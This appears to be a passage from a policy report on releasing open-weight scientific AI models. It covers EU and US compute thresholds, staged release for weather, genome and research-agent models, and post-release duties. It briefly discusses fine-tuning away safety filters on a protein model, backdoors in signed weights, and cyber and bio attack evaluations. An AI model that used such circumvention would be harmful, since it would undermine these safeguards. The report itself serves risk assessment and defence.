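If Genesis-Science-1 has the same share of active weights and number of training tokens as Trinity Large, training it will take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵ and a thirtieth of the American ones. To reach the European threshold, Arcee would have to train on about 51 trillion tokens, three times as many as for Trinity Large. The EU also counts the computing used to make synthetic training data, so Arcee should track that too.

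The EU exempts open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold from several documentation duties. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, so European law could make Arcee disclose more about its pretraining data than any of the American rules do. The Commission interprets "open source" strictly, and a developer that imposed a resale limit like Amazon's would probably lose the exemption. The Act also excludes models made solely for scientific research, but Arcee would be unwise to rely on this for a language model that anyone could use for other work.

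### Three release decisions

Before releasing a weather model, a laboratory mainly needs evidence about the model's mistakes. It should test the model on severe storms that were absent from training and compare the results with conventional forecasts. It also has to confirm that it may legally redistribute any data it plans to publish. If it may, a full release with code, data and checkpoints is the best choice, even if the model handles the strongest storms badly. If it does, the laboratory should publish those failures prominently and advise against using the model alone for emergency warnings. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts already publishes the weights of its AI forecasting system. A laboratory should not make a full release if the model was trained on restricted military observations, or if someone had adapted it to predict how a toxic cloud would spread through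 a particular city.

Whether and how to release a genome model trained on viral data depends heavily on which viruses the data cover and whose data they are. If a laboratory trained the model partly on unpublished measurements of how mutations affect the spread of human viruses, it should compare the model with the best public tools and with an otherwise identical model trained without the viral data. It also needs to find out how much of the performance gap between the two models an outsider could close by fine-tuning the second on public sequences. Unless the viral data add almost nothing, the laboratory should publish the model trained without them and let approved researchers use the full model inside a secure computer system.

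A full release would instead be reasonable if the viruses infected only bacteria and the tests found no wider ability. If all the viral data were already public, restricting the model would achieve less, because Maiwald and colleagues restored a filtered protein model for under $100 in computing. The laboratory might still start with managed access to avoid saving attackers that work. Reliable screening of all DNA orders would strengthen the case for wider access but would not justify publishing a model that could help experts make a virus more dangerous.

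The trillion-parameter research agent is the hardest of the three to decide on. DOE would need worst-case tests in cyber, biology, chemistry and nuclear work, with and without the laboratories' material. These tests would compare the agent with retrained versions of Ergo, Muse Spark Open and the best Chinese models. The testers should also check whether the agent repeats planted secrets or private text from its training data.

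A staged release would suit this agent best. Laboratory staff could use it on DOE's computers for a month while vetted outsiders attacked a copy. DOE could then publish the weights if the retrained model stayed below the absolute limits and added little to the danger from existing open models. Suppose the retrained model completed 14 steps of AISI's 32-step network attack, and the best retrained version of an existing open model completed 13. One extra step would be weak evidence of a new danger, particularly if results varied between attempts. If the retrained model regularly finished all 32 steps and no existing open model came close, DOE should keep the agent as a hosted service until defenders had time to respond.

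If the laboratories' material caused most of the added danger, Arcee could remove the relevant part and retrain from an earlier checkpoint. If stronger open models appeared during testing, there would be less reason to hold this one back, but DOE should still apply its absolute limits. A promise to publish by December is not a good reason to skip a stage.

### Duties after release

Users first need to know that they have the genuine model. The developer can calculate a checksum for each file and sign the list with a private digital key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the list came from the developer, and recalculate the checksums to confirm that the files have not changed. At two gigabytes a second, checking two terabytes would take about 17 minutes. The developer should also use a file format that stores only numbers, because some older formats can run hidden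 code when a user opens them. Weights with a valid signature could still contain a backdoor or a scientific error.

The developer should offer a private way to report dangerous flaws and publish a deadline for its replies. Ordinary scientific errors can go straight onto a public list. Fixing either kind of problem means training and testing a new version. DOE could invite users to register an email address when they download the model, so that it can warn the laboratories and universities that rely on it. Registration would not stop an attacker.

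Modified versions, or derivatives, create more work. Each official version for a scientific field should have its own name, signature and tests, and should identify the exact weights it started from. Unofficial versions will be less consistently documented. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* cites an audit of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in which 95.8 per cent of models labelled "permissive" lacked the licence text their licences required. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence designed for AI models. A clearer licence would help careful users, but the developer would still have to look for copies that misuse the model's name or claim DOE's approval.

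After release, hosting companies can watch for abuse, suspend accounts and withdraw a faulty version from their own services, which the developer can no longer do. DOE and Arcee should agree on contacts and response times with the largest hosts before release. Attackers with enough expensive hardware can avoid hosts by running the model themselves, but those without it would find this harder with a trillion-weight model than with a small one.

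If DOE discovers after release that the model has a dangerous ability, it should first tell the people who can reduce the harm. For a cyber risk, these would include software maintainers and network defenders. For a biological risk, they would include DNA synthesis companies and health agencies. A public warning may have to wait until they have acted, since attackers could learn from it what to look for. DOE and Arcee can then remove the official download, ask hosts and sharing sites to do the same, publish the checksums of the affected files and offer a safer replacement. These steps won't delete private copies, but they will make new ones harder to find and give honest users a reason to switch.

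Withdrawing a version of a model makes it harder to reproduce research that depended on it. DOE should keep the original weights and serving software in a secure archive, where approved researchers can rerun disputed work.
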